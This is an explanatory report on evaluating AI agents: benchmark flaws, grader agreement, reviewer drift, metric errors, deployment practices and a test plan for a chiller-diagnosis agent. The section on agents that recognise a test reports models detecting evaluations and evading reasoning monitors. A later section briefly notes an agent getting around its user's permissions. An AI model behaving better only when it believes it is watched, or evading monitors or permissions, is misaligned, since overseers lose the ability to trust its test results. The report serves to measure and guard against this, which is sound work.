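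Faulty tasks can also make scores too high. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. τ-bench grades the final state of the database, so an agent that does nothing passes when the right response is to refuse a change. If such an agent passed a similar share of the 26 clean tasks, it would beat Claude 3 Haiku, which succeeded on 20.5% of them.

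Zhu and colleagues found faulty tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks and faulty scoring in seven. Epoch AI, a research group, has had similar results in its own reviews. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the group had verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and couldn't judge four others because too little information about them had been published.

Even a sound task can produce misleading scores if a language model plays the user. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A gap of a few points between two published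 scores may therefore arise because the tests used different simulated customers.

### Graders who disagree or change their minds

Two graders may apply different standards to the same diagnosis, and a single grader may give a different verdict when it grades the same diagnosis again. Averaging several grades from one grader reduces the effect of its changing verdicts but doesn't change its standard. If the AssetOpsBench judge, which grades every trajectory five times, is too lenient about missing evidence, it will probably be too lenient all five times.

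Caban also cites measurements by Gurram of how well automatic graders match people. The figures are kappas.

| Graders compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.835 |
| GPT-4o-mini and people | 0.567 |
| A panel of three language models and people | 0.432 |
| A program that searches for expected text and people | 0.049 |

The text-matching program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but its verdicts match human ones barely more than they would by chance. The panel did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help.

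A biased grader distorts the success rate in a way that an evaluator can calculate:

measured success rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true success rate, m is the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Suppose a judge fails 10% of correct chiller diagnoses and passes 30% of wrong ones. An agent with a true success rate of 80% scores 78%, so the judge looks accurate. But if the agent's true success rate rises to 90%, its score rises only to 84%, a measured gain of 6 points instead of 10.

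An unstable grader distorts measures of consistency more than measures of accuracy. If the grader randomly marks 5% of correct diagnoses as wrong, an agent that solves every case on every run gets a pass^5 of 0.77 and, over many runs, an outcome consistency of 0.81.

### How often papers report agreement

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related grading methods from 2022 to 2026, and sorted them by how they report agreement between graders:

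| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement statistic of any kind, or one that doesn't measure agreement | 26 | 47% |
| A statistic that doesn't suit the way the graders worked | 11 | 20% |
| Raw percentage agreement only | 5 | 9% |
| A suitable statistic without a stated standard for judging it | 2 | 4% |
| A suitable statistic with an explanation | 11 | 20% |

Caban coded all the papers, and three language models from different companies then coded them independently, five times each. Agreement among the four coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.834 on which statistic a paper reports but only 0.549 on whether the paper used a statistic correctly. Alpha resembles kappa but works for any number of coders. Caban counts 80% of the papers as falling short, but the four coders' figures range from 61% to 84%. The 47% in the first row is more reliable because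 it depends mainly on what the papers contain.

The models gave the same answer about the reported statistic in 95% to 100% of repeated runs, but 8–10% of the quotations they supplied as evidence don't appear in the papers. Consistent answers from a model judge therefore don't guarantee that the evidence it cites is real.

Even the 47% can't be taken as an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 contain no grading study. The first row also includes benchmarks such as τ-bench and GAIA, where a program applies a fixed rule and there is no second grader to compare it with. Caban counts these as a gap because nobody has measured whether the rule matches human judgement. The kappa of 0.049 for text matching suggests the concern is reasonable, though not every rule will be so poor.

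Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether an agent goes into use, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.67 for exploratory work. Caban also suggests multiplying the shares of validity that remain after each stage. An evaluation that loses 30% of its validity to bad tasks, 20% to simulated users and 25% to poor grading would keep at most 42%. This is a useful warning that errors accumulate, but the product isn't a real percentage because the three factors measure different things. Errors in a score can also cancel out, as they nearly did for the chiller agent at 80%.

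### Separating a changed agent from a changed reviewer

Once an agent is in use, the agent, its users and its graders can all change between evaluations. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a nine-category checklist that included delays, interruptions, frozen video and the structure of the conversation.

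Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On the same batches, reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. The researchers treat each score as a sum:

score = state of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise

Within a batch, the agent's state is the same for both reviewers, so the difference between their average scores measures how much stricter one is than the other. Adjusting reviewer B's scores by this difference puts all 14 batches on reviewer A's scale. The adjustment assumes that the firm didn't send one reviewer the harder interviews, and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90, but B was stricter in all nine batches that both scored.

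The adjustment changes the conclusion. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because reviewer B's arrival pulled it down by 0.34. Over the whole period, the raw trend was flat, while the adjusted and smoothed score rose by 0.53. Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar improvement, which is good evidence that the adjustment didn't create it.

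Reviewer B's strictness varied by item, so subtracting one number to correct for it wouldn't have been enough. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than reviewer A on delays, but the two agreed closely on whether the video froze, because rating a delay requires a judgement of degree while a freeze is an event to record. Although reviewer B was stricter on the checklist, they reported fewer critical failures, such as a lost session.

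### Movement without a release

The firm released new versions of the agent on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest single step in the adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, more than five weeks from any release. The critical-failure rate followed a different path, rising from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May, then falling to 2.5% by August.

Zhang and Esposito give three possible reasons for movement between releases, which their data can't separate:

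- Someone may have changed a setting or prompt stored outside the code repository.
- The model's supplier may have updated it without changing its version name.
- The interviews may have changed. Software jobs, for example, rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

They also estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. If a score drifts randomly, the uncertainty about its current value grows roughly with the square root of the time since the last test. At the rate they measured, that uncertainty would match the effect of the largest release after about five weeks. The 95% interval runs from one to 21 weeks, and the estimate depends heavily on the step in late May. Without that step, the data are consistent with no drift outside the releases. Five weeks is therefore a rough estimate for one agent and can't be assumed to hold for others.

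The study also cannot show that evaluating the agent improved it. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no period without evaluation to compare against, and the change log doesn't link any repair to a reviewer's finding. If both reviewers gradually became more lenient, that would also look like improvement. Support tickets provide some independent evidence that the agent improved, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. They don't establish the size of the improvement, because the kind of candidate who complains may also have changed.

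In a version the firm was testing before release, reviewers disliked something that none of the checklist's nine categories covered. Their average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist score barely changed.

### A latency of 25 days

A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audits records from Praxa, an AI agent application. Creadore lists a Praxa address, so the audit appears to be internal, though its findings are unfavorable to the company.

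Praxa's database has a latency field for tool calls. The 99th percentile of its 8,395 values was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (almost 25 days), which is the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. When a user's device never reported the result of a call, a clean-up procedure later closed the call and recorded the time since it had started as its latency. The field therefore mixed the time that tools took to run with the age of abandoned calls.

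| Calls included | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded values | 1.8 s | 24.9 days |
| All except the 121 at the storage limit | 1.7 s | 5.2 days |
| Completed calls timed by the server | 1.6 s | 38 s |

Deleting the obviously impossible values doesn't solve the problem, because many abandoned calls were closed before they reached the limit. The median hardly changes, so anyone who looked only at it would have missed the error.

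Missing values also need care. Of the 7,505 completed server calls, 437 have no recorded time. Of the rest, 98.6% took at most 30 seconds. That share of all completed calls would be 92.8% if every call with a missing time took longer than 30 seconds, and 98.7% if none did. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming that the missing calls resemble the others.

Creadore and Woakz found two more figures that were correct but easy to misread:

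- A test of which tools the software offers to the model reported no failures that would block a release, although 27 of its 139 cases failed. The developers had exempted all 27 as known gaps.
- Condensing a long conversation cut the input to the next request by 94%. Counting the request that triggered the condensing as well, the saving was 47%, and the two requests together took 28% longer. These figures come from a single conversation.

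The audit covers selected records from one system, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The first error could easily occur at the chiller plant. If the plant's software counts response time until someone closes the draft work order, a draft that a supervisor forgets for three weeks will be recorded as a very slow diagnosis.

### How well scores predict useful work

Even when the tasks, grading and records are sound, a high score may not mean that an agent is useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. Designers also favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

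Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

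An index can hide such differences because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. Lee describes this for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Both models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks in October. Models that were nearly tied on the index were therefore tied on the work tasks in October but 17 points apart in November.

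However, the October round of the work test had only 11 tasks, so a single task going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by 9 points. Other tests of realistic work also rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they found it weak at software engineering. Epoch AI's results are strong evidence that an index can miss large differences, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

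The same model's score can also vary widely between tests. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an agent's work on a freelance project with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 has the highest rate of acceptable projects so far, 15.8%. On the public version of GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, the same model scored 78.6%, according to a leaderboard from the company Mercor.

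Mercor also wrote an extended version of GDPval. Of the five models listed, Fable 5 scored lowest on the public version but highest on the extended one, at 65.3%. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 85.2% to 57.8%. Uneven drops like these could mean that some developers had trained their models for the public tasks, or that the new tasks suit different models. Mercor has a commercial interest in new test sets, so an independent comparison would be useful.

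### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that behaviour has worsened, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

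An agent's violation rate in tests can fall without any change in its conduct in real use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it identifies as tests and in 5% of all other runs. If it identifies 80% of test runs, its measured violation rate is 1.8%. If the next version identifies every test run but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 1%.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and it is also hard to show that a model hasn't recognised one. An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model thought the work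 was real.

Recognising a test matters more for the chiller agent's conduct than for its diagnosis. It wouldn't help the agent work out why a condenser is running hot, but it might lead the agent to leave a technician's password alone. Machine names such as "test_chiller" or a maintenance system with no other users would make the test easy to recognise.

### Checks for each kind of error

| Possible error | Check | Warning sign |
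|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | Run a known correct solution and an agent that does nothing. Have an engineer review tasks that several confident agents fail. | The correct solution fails, or the idle agent passes |
| Graders with different standards | Have two engineers and the judge grade the same random sample without seeing each other's verdicts | The judge agrees with the engineers much less than they agree with each other |
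| An unstable grader | Grade the same runs again | Verdicts change |
| A changed team of reviewers, or a new version of the judge | Give part of every batch to two graders and keep at least one grader from batch to batch. Mix in old runs for regrading. | Old runs receive new scores |
| A drifting agent | Repeat a fixed set of cases on a schedule and after every release | Scores move although nobody logged a change |
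| A misleading metric | Write down which events start and stop the measurement, trace extreme values to the log, and count missing values | A value equals a storage limit, or the total leaves out part of the work |
| A poor link with useful work | Compare scores with an outcome outside the test, such as faults that return within a month of a repair | Scores rise but outcomes don't |
| A recognised test | Run the same case with and without signs that it is a test | The agent behaves better when the signs are present |

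Repeating a fixed set of cases would also have helped answer the question the interview study couldn't. If scores change on live work but not on the fixed cases, the work or the graders have probably changed. If both sets of scores change, the agent is the more likely cause, provided that old runs get the same scores when regraded.

Double grading a small sample can reveal a bad judge. If the judge and an engineer agree on 45 of 50 randomly chosen diagnoses, their true rate of agreement is probably between 79% and 96%. That range is too wide to certify a good judge, but it is enough to reject this one if the plant requires 98% agreement with its engineers.

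## How teams test agents before and during use

Few teams test an agent this thoroughly before deploying it. Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of what teams do instead. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with agents in a final pilot. They also collected 306 valid online survey responses, and drew their main results from the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

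In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people checked whether the agent's output was right. LLM judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%) were less common. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% doesn't show how much of the checking people did. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Some sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest, which can catch mistakes that the judge passes with high confidence.

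Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. They relied on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which send some users to a new version and compare its results with the old version's. Of the other five teams, one had experts write its benchmark's answers from scratch, and four built their benchmarks from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

Agents also had little autonomy. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers set the order of tasks in advance.

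These percentages are imprecise. The 74% comes from 31 answers and the 68% from 60, so by chance alone the true shares could be anywhere from 57% to 86% and from 56% to 79%, respectively. The researchers relied on their own networks to find survey respondents, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. The percentages cover only systems in production or a pilot. The researchers report separate results for all 306 responses, which include prototypes and retired systems. The data are more than a year old, and the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

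### Limiting what the agent can do

Teams that couldn't test for every failure limited the damage a failure could do. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates software incidents, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. One agent that converts old code tries its changes there, and other software checks them before they reach the real system. Another team put its own interface between the agent and the production tools so the agent could call only approved functions.

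These measures have gaps. A read-only chiller agent can't shut anything down, but its wrong diagnosis can still lead an engineer to clean tubes unnecessarily. Read-only access also depends on which credentials the agent can reach, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. One interviewed team gave its agent its user's permissions, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. A sandbox works best when a program can check the result, as automatic tests do for code, but there is no such test for a diagnosis.

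An approval step stops a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. A plant can measure how often that happens by mixing a few drafts with known errors into the supervisor's queue. If the supervisor approves all the flawed drafts, the review isn't protecting the plant, no matter how many drafts the supervisor checks.

Open-source projects also rely on limiting what agents can do. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 agent projects and found that most quality checks cover basic functions and restrict high-risk actions. These restrictions often miss some of the ways the model can act. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agents in which only 7–8% of tests covered areas such as security, performance or recovery from faults.

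### What later surveys add

In an August 2026 VentureBeat survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said their organisation let agents make some production changes with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) interprets the drop as a meaningful shift among the surveyed organisations.

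The evidence for a shift is thin. The August survey had 140 self-selected respondents, and July's were a separate group. More respondents made the final decision on buying AI in August (53%) than in July (44%). Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. The two groups probably differed in other ways too. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, and so many companies are unlikely to have adopted them within a month.

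The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for some low-risk work with the 24% that were still working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

In the August sample alone, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one agent or LLM feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. This suggests that passing an internal test is weak protection against such failures, although the 61% isn't a failure rate, because a company that releases more features has more chances to see one fail.

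Surveys by companies that sell developer tools also show gaps in testing, though these companies have a commercial interest in finding them. In Harness's 2026 survey of 700 technology professionals at large companies, 74% were confident their tests would catch a serious failure, but only 19% had an automatic gate that blocked every bad release. Harness also reports that gradual releases are far less common for agents than for ordinary code. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 52.4% of organisations tested agents on prepared cases and 37.3% evaluated them in live use.

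Teams may now be less cautious in one respect than Pan and colleagues found. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), based on a survey with 1,048 responses, reports that engineering teams are increasingly giving agents write access. These teams can still require approval, but they can no longer rely on read-only access to contain mistakes.

### From prepared cases to live work

A team can expose an agent to real work gradually, so that it finds most failures while they are still cheap.

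| Stage | What the plant does | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Runs the agent on prepared cases, with faults and rewordings | Erratic results, fragility and rule violations | Problems that nobody thought to include |
| Replay of past cases | Gives the agent the records of a real job as they stood at the time | Whether the agent repeats a known failure | What would have followed from a different action |
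| Shadow mode | Runs the agent on live requests but blocks its actions | The current mix of requests, real delays and gaps in the data | The effects of its actions, and how staff respond to its advice |
| Limited release | Gives the agent a small share of the real work | Actual outcomes | Most rare failures, because there are few cases |
| Continued monitoring | Samples runs and tracks outcomes for as long as the agent is in use | Gradual changes and new kinds of fault | Mistakes that leave no trace in the log or the outcome |

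In some offline tests, a model simulates the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) checked one such simulation against real conversations at the bank Nubank, using four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. Random guessing would get both the best and the worst right one time in 12, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. A simpler simulator, made by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the best version last.

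The simulated customers were also much wordier than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but in only 22% of simulated ones. Nubank uses the simulation to decide which versions deserve a live test, which is sensible given how rough the simulation is. The results of the agent's actions are simulated too, so the simulation can't test the bank's own systems or how quickly they respond.

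Replaying a failed case is difficult because running it again rarely reproduces the failure. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that records each response during a run. A developer can then run only the part under repair and take the other responses from the record. On six recorded failures, the resulting tests flagged the unrepaired code every time and accepted the repairs. This method works well for checking a change to the scaffold. To check a new model, however, the plant has to let it work through the case itself, because the recorded answers came from the old model.

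Shadow mode lets the plant test the agent on requests that nobody selected. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends it to measure how often real inputs fall outside what the agent was built for, and to find privacy leaks before they do harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers learned controllers, not LLM agents, also places shadow mode before any live trial in most safety-critical networks.

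At the chiller plant, the engineer should record a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. If the two disagree, the plant has to wait until the repair to find out which was right, since engineers make mistakes too. The test becomes artificial once the agent tries to act. If it files a work order, for example, the software has to either simulate a reply or end the run.

After shadow mode and before it works independently, an agent can propose actions for staff to accept or correct. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) monitors the agent at this stage by the share of proposals staff accept. A high share suggests the proposals are good only if staff still read them before accepting.

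*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria for a limited release in advance. This makes it harder for a team that has spent months on an agent to explain away a bad result. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank first gave each new version of its card-delivery agent 1% of the traffic. The versions that did better in offline tests generally got better ratings from customers. But Nubank had used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

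A plant can't copy the 1%, because at 1,000 diagnoses a year that would be only ten cases. It would do better to start with one kind of job, such as tube cleaning, on a few machines it can run without.

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded workload fully matches live traffic, so monitoring has to continue after full release. Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool calls. They also want experts to regularly read a sample of trajectories, and users to be able to report failures, with each report linked to the relevant run. The plant should keep the previous version ready so that it can switch back while engineers look for the cause of a failure.

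### Why a new model needs a new test

Upgrading an agent's model can make the agent perform worse. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that one coding agent, Live-SWE-agent, fell from 78.0% to 71.2% on a standard set of tasks when it switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Another agent, mini-SWE-agent, lost only 1.2 points after the same upgrade. The loss therefore depended on how the model and the scaffold worked together, which a developer can't tell from the new model's own scores. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its agents.

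At Nubank, GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before answering without being told to, but GPT-5 followed its instructions more literally and skipped the lookup. After the team added an explicit instruction, the GPT-5 version did better with customers than the GPT-4.1 version. Gupta and colleagues now run the full set of evaluations before every model change.

Nubank later considered replacing GPT-5.2 in another agent with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model it could download. In simulated conversations, the new model failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Alcobaça and colleagues revised the prompt to reduce these failures before any customer used the new version. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, while satisfaction did not change significantly. The team needed both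 tests, because the first simulation results alone would have led it to reject a good replacement, and going straight to the live test would have exposed customers to the retrieval failures.

A provider can also change a model without renaming it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but a single failure could equally be ordinary variation between runs.

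*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends staying on one exact model version, logging that version with every decision, and replaying recorded faults at each update. The agent passes if an independent check accepts its action, even if the wording of its response has changed. Staying on one version gives the plant time to run this test, but only until the provider retires the old model.

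### A test plan for the chiller agent

The following plan is illustrative, and a real plant would replace its assumed limits with its own. It adapts the rounds that Rabanser and colleagues used. Of the 100 test cases, 80 are solved faults from the plant's files. The other 20 are copies of solved cases from which an engineer has removed the record needed to settle the diagnosis. The agent passes these 20 only if it reports what is missing.

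| Round | Runs | Cost at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Five baseline runs of each case | 500 | $250 |
| Five rewordings of each request, one run each | 500 | $250 |
| One run of each case with tool faults | 100 | $50 |
| One run of each case with a changed interface | 100 | $50 |
| Total | 1,200 | $600 |

The repeated runs let engineers compare versions. If two versions each succeed about 80% of the time, their measured success rates can easily differ by chance by up to 5 percentage points over 500 baseline runs, and by up to 11 points over 100. The fault and interface rounds have only 100 runs each, so the plant could miss a drop of less than about 9 points from the baseline. If one fault particularly worries the engineers, they should repeat that round. The $600 covers only the runs. Preparing 100 sound cases and checking the grades will probably cost more.

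The middle column below gives the limits when a supervisor approves each of the agent's work orders, and the right-hand column gives the limits when the agent files orders for tube cleaning by itself.

| Measure | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work orders, 80 solvable cases | At least 80% | At least 96% |
| Solvable cases correct in all five baseline runs | At least 60% | At least 92% |
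| Success in each of the three disturbed rounds | At least 75% | At least 95% |
| Missing record reported, 20 unsolvable cases | At least 80% | At least 96% |
| Severe failures, such as an order for the wrong machine | None in 1,200 runs | None in 6,000 runs |
| Response time | 95% of runs within 5 minutes | The same, and the scaffold alerts an engineer after 20 minutes |
| Cost | Average of at most $1, and no run above $5 | The same, and the scaffold stops any run at $5 |

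Without a supervisor, the first five limits are five times stricter, because the plan assumes that a supervisor catches four in five mistakes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 20 of every 100 work orders are wrong and 4 get past the supervisor. To let through no more than 4 without a supervisor, the agent has to be right 96% of the time. The plant should replace the four-in-five figure with the share of mistakes its supervisor actually catches in drafts with known errors. During the test, the evaluator counts a severe failure even if a supervisor would have caught it.

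Limits on speed and cost don't need to tighten in the same way. Nobody is waiting to approve the draft, and the plant saves the $3 it spent on each check. It could use some of that money to have a second model review the order. But nobody may notice now if a run hangs or loops, so the scaffold has to stop it.

Six thousand runs would cost $3,000 and require far more than 100 different cases, because repeated runs of one case are weak evidence about how the agent handles others. Most plants don't have that many cases. A plant that can't show by testing that its agent meets this limit can restrict the agent's account to cleaning orders and delay each order by a day so an engineer can cancel it.

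An agent that passes in the middle column would then run in shadow mode for three months, which gives about 250 new diagnoses at a rate of 1,000 a year. It would then draft real work orders for approval. The plant would repeat all 1,200 runs whenever it changed the model, the instructions or a tool, and run each case once a month for $50 to check for unannounced changes.

The plan does not let the agent control a chiller. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* still rates chiller diagnosis as suitable only for research, citing a system that was 89% accurate on past data from one building. It gives direct control by a language model the same rating because researchers have tested it only in simulation and have not validated its safety.

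### One score or several pass marks

A single combined score would make this table easier to use, but it can hide the weakness that matters most. Consider two more chiller agents:

| Measure | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Missing records reported | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages are almost equal, but when the deciding record is missing, agent E fails to report this 60% of the time, and the supervisor may approve a work order that has no supporting evidence. A separate pass mark of 0.80 for cases with missing records would reject agent E regardless of its scores on other cases.

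Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. They also argue that the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works without review.

A good agent can miss a pass mark by chance. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% will miss an 80% mark about half the time. Missing at least one mark becomes more likely as the number of marks grows. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent marks will miss at least one 30% of the time. The plant can rerun a failed round, but it has to count all the runs together, because repeating a test until the agent passes would also let bad agents through.

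The marks are also a matter of judgement. Huo and colleagues note that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can tune an agent to the metrics without fixing what makes it fail. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

A plant can use both methods. It needs separate pass marks for severe failures and unreported gaps in the data, because a higher success rate doesn't make up for them. For comparing the agents that pass, a combined score in dollars is more useful than an average of percentages. Suppose an undetected wrong diagnosis costs $1,000 and the supervisor still catches four in five wrong diagnoses. An agent that costs $0.50 per run and is right 80% of the time then costs $43.50 per diagnosis: $0.50 for the run, $3 for the check and $40 for the mistakes the supervisor misses.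 An agent that costs $2 per run and is right 85% of the time costs $35 per diagnosis, so the plant should choose it despite the higher price per run.
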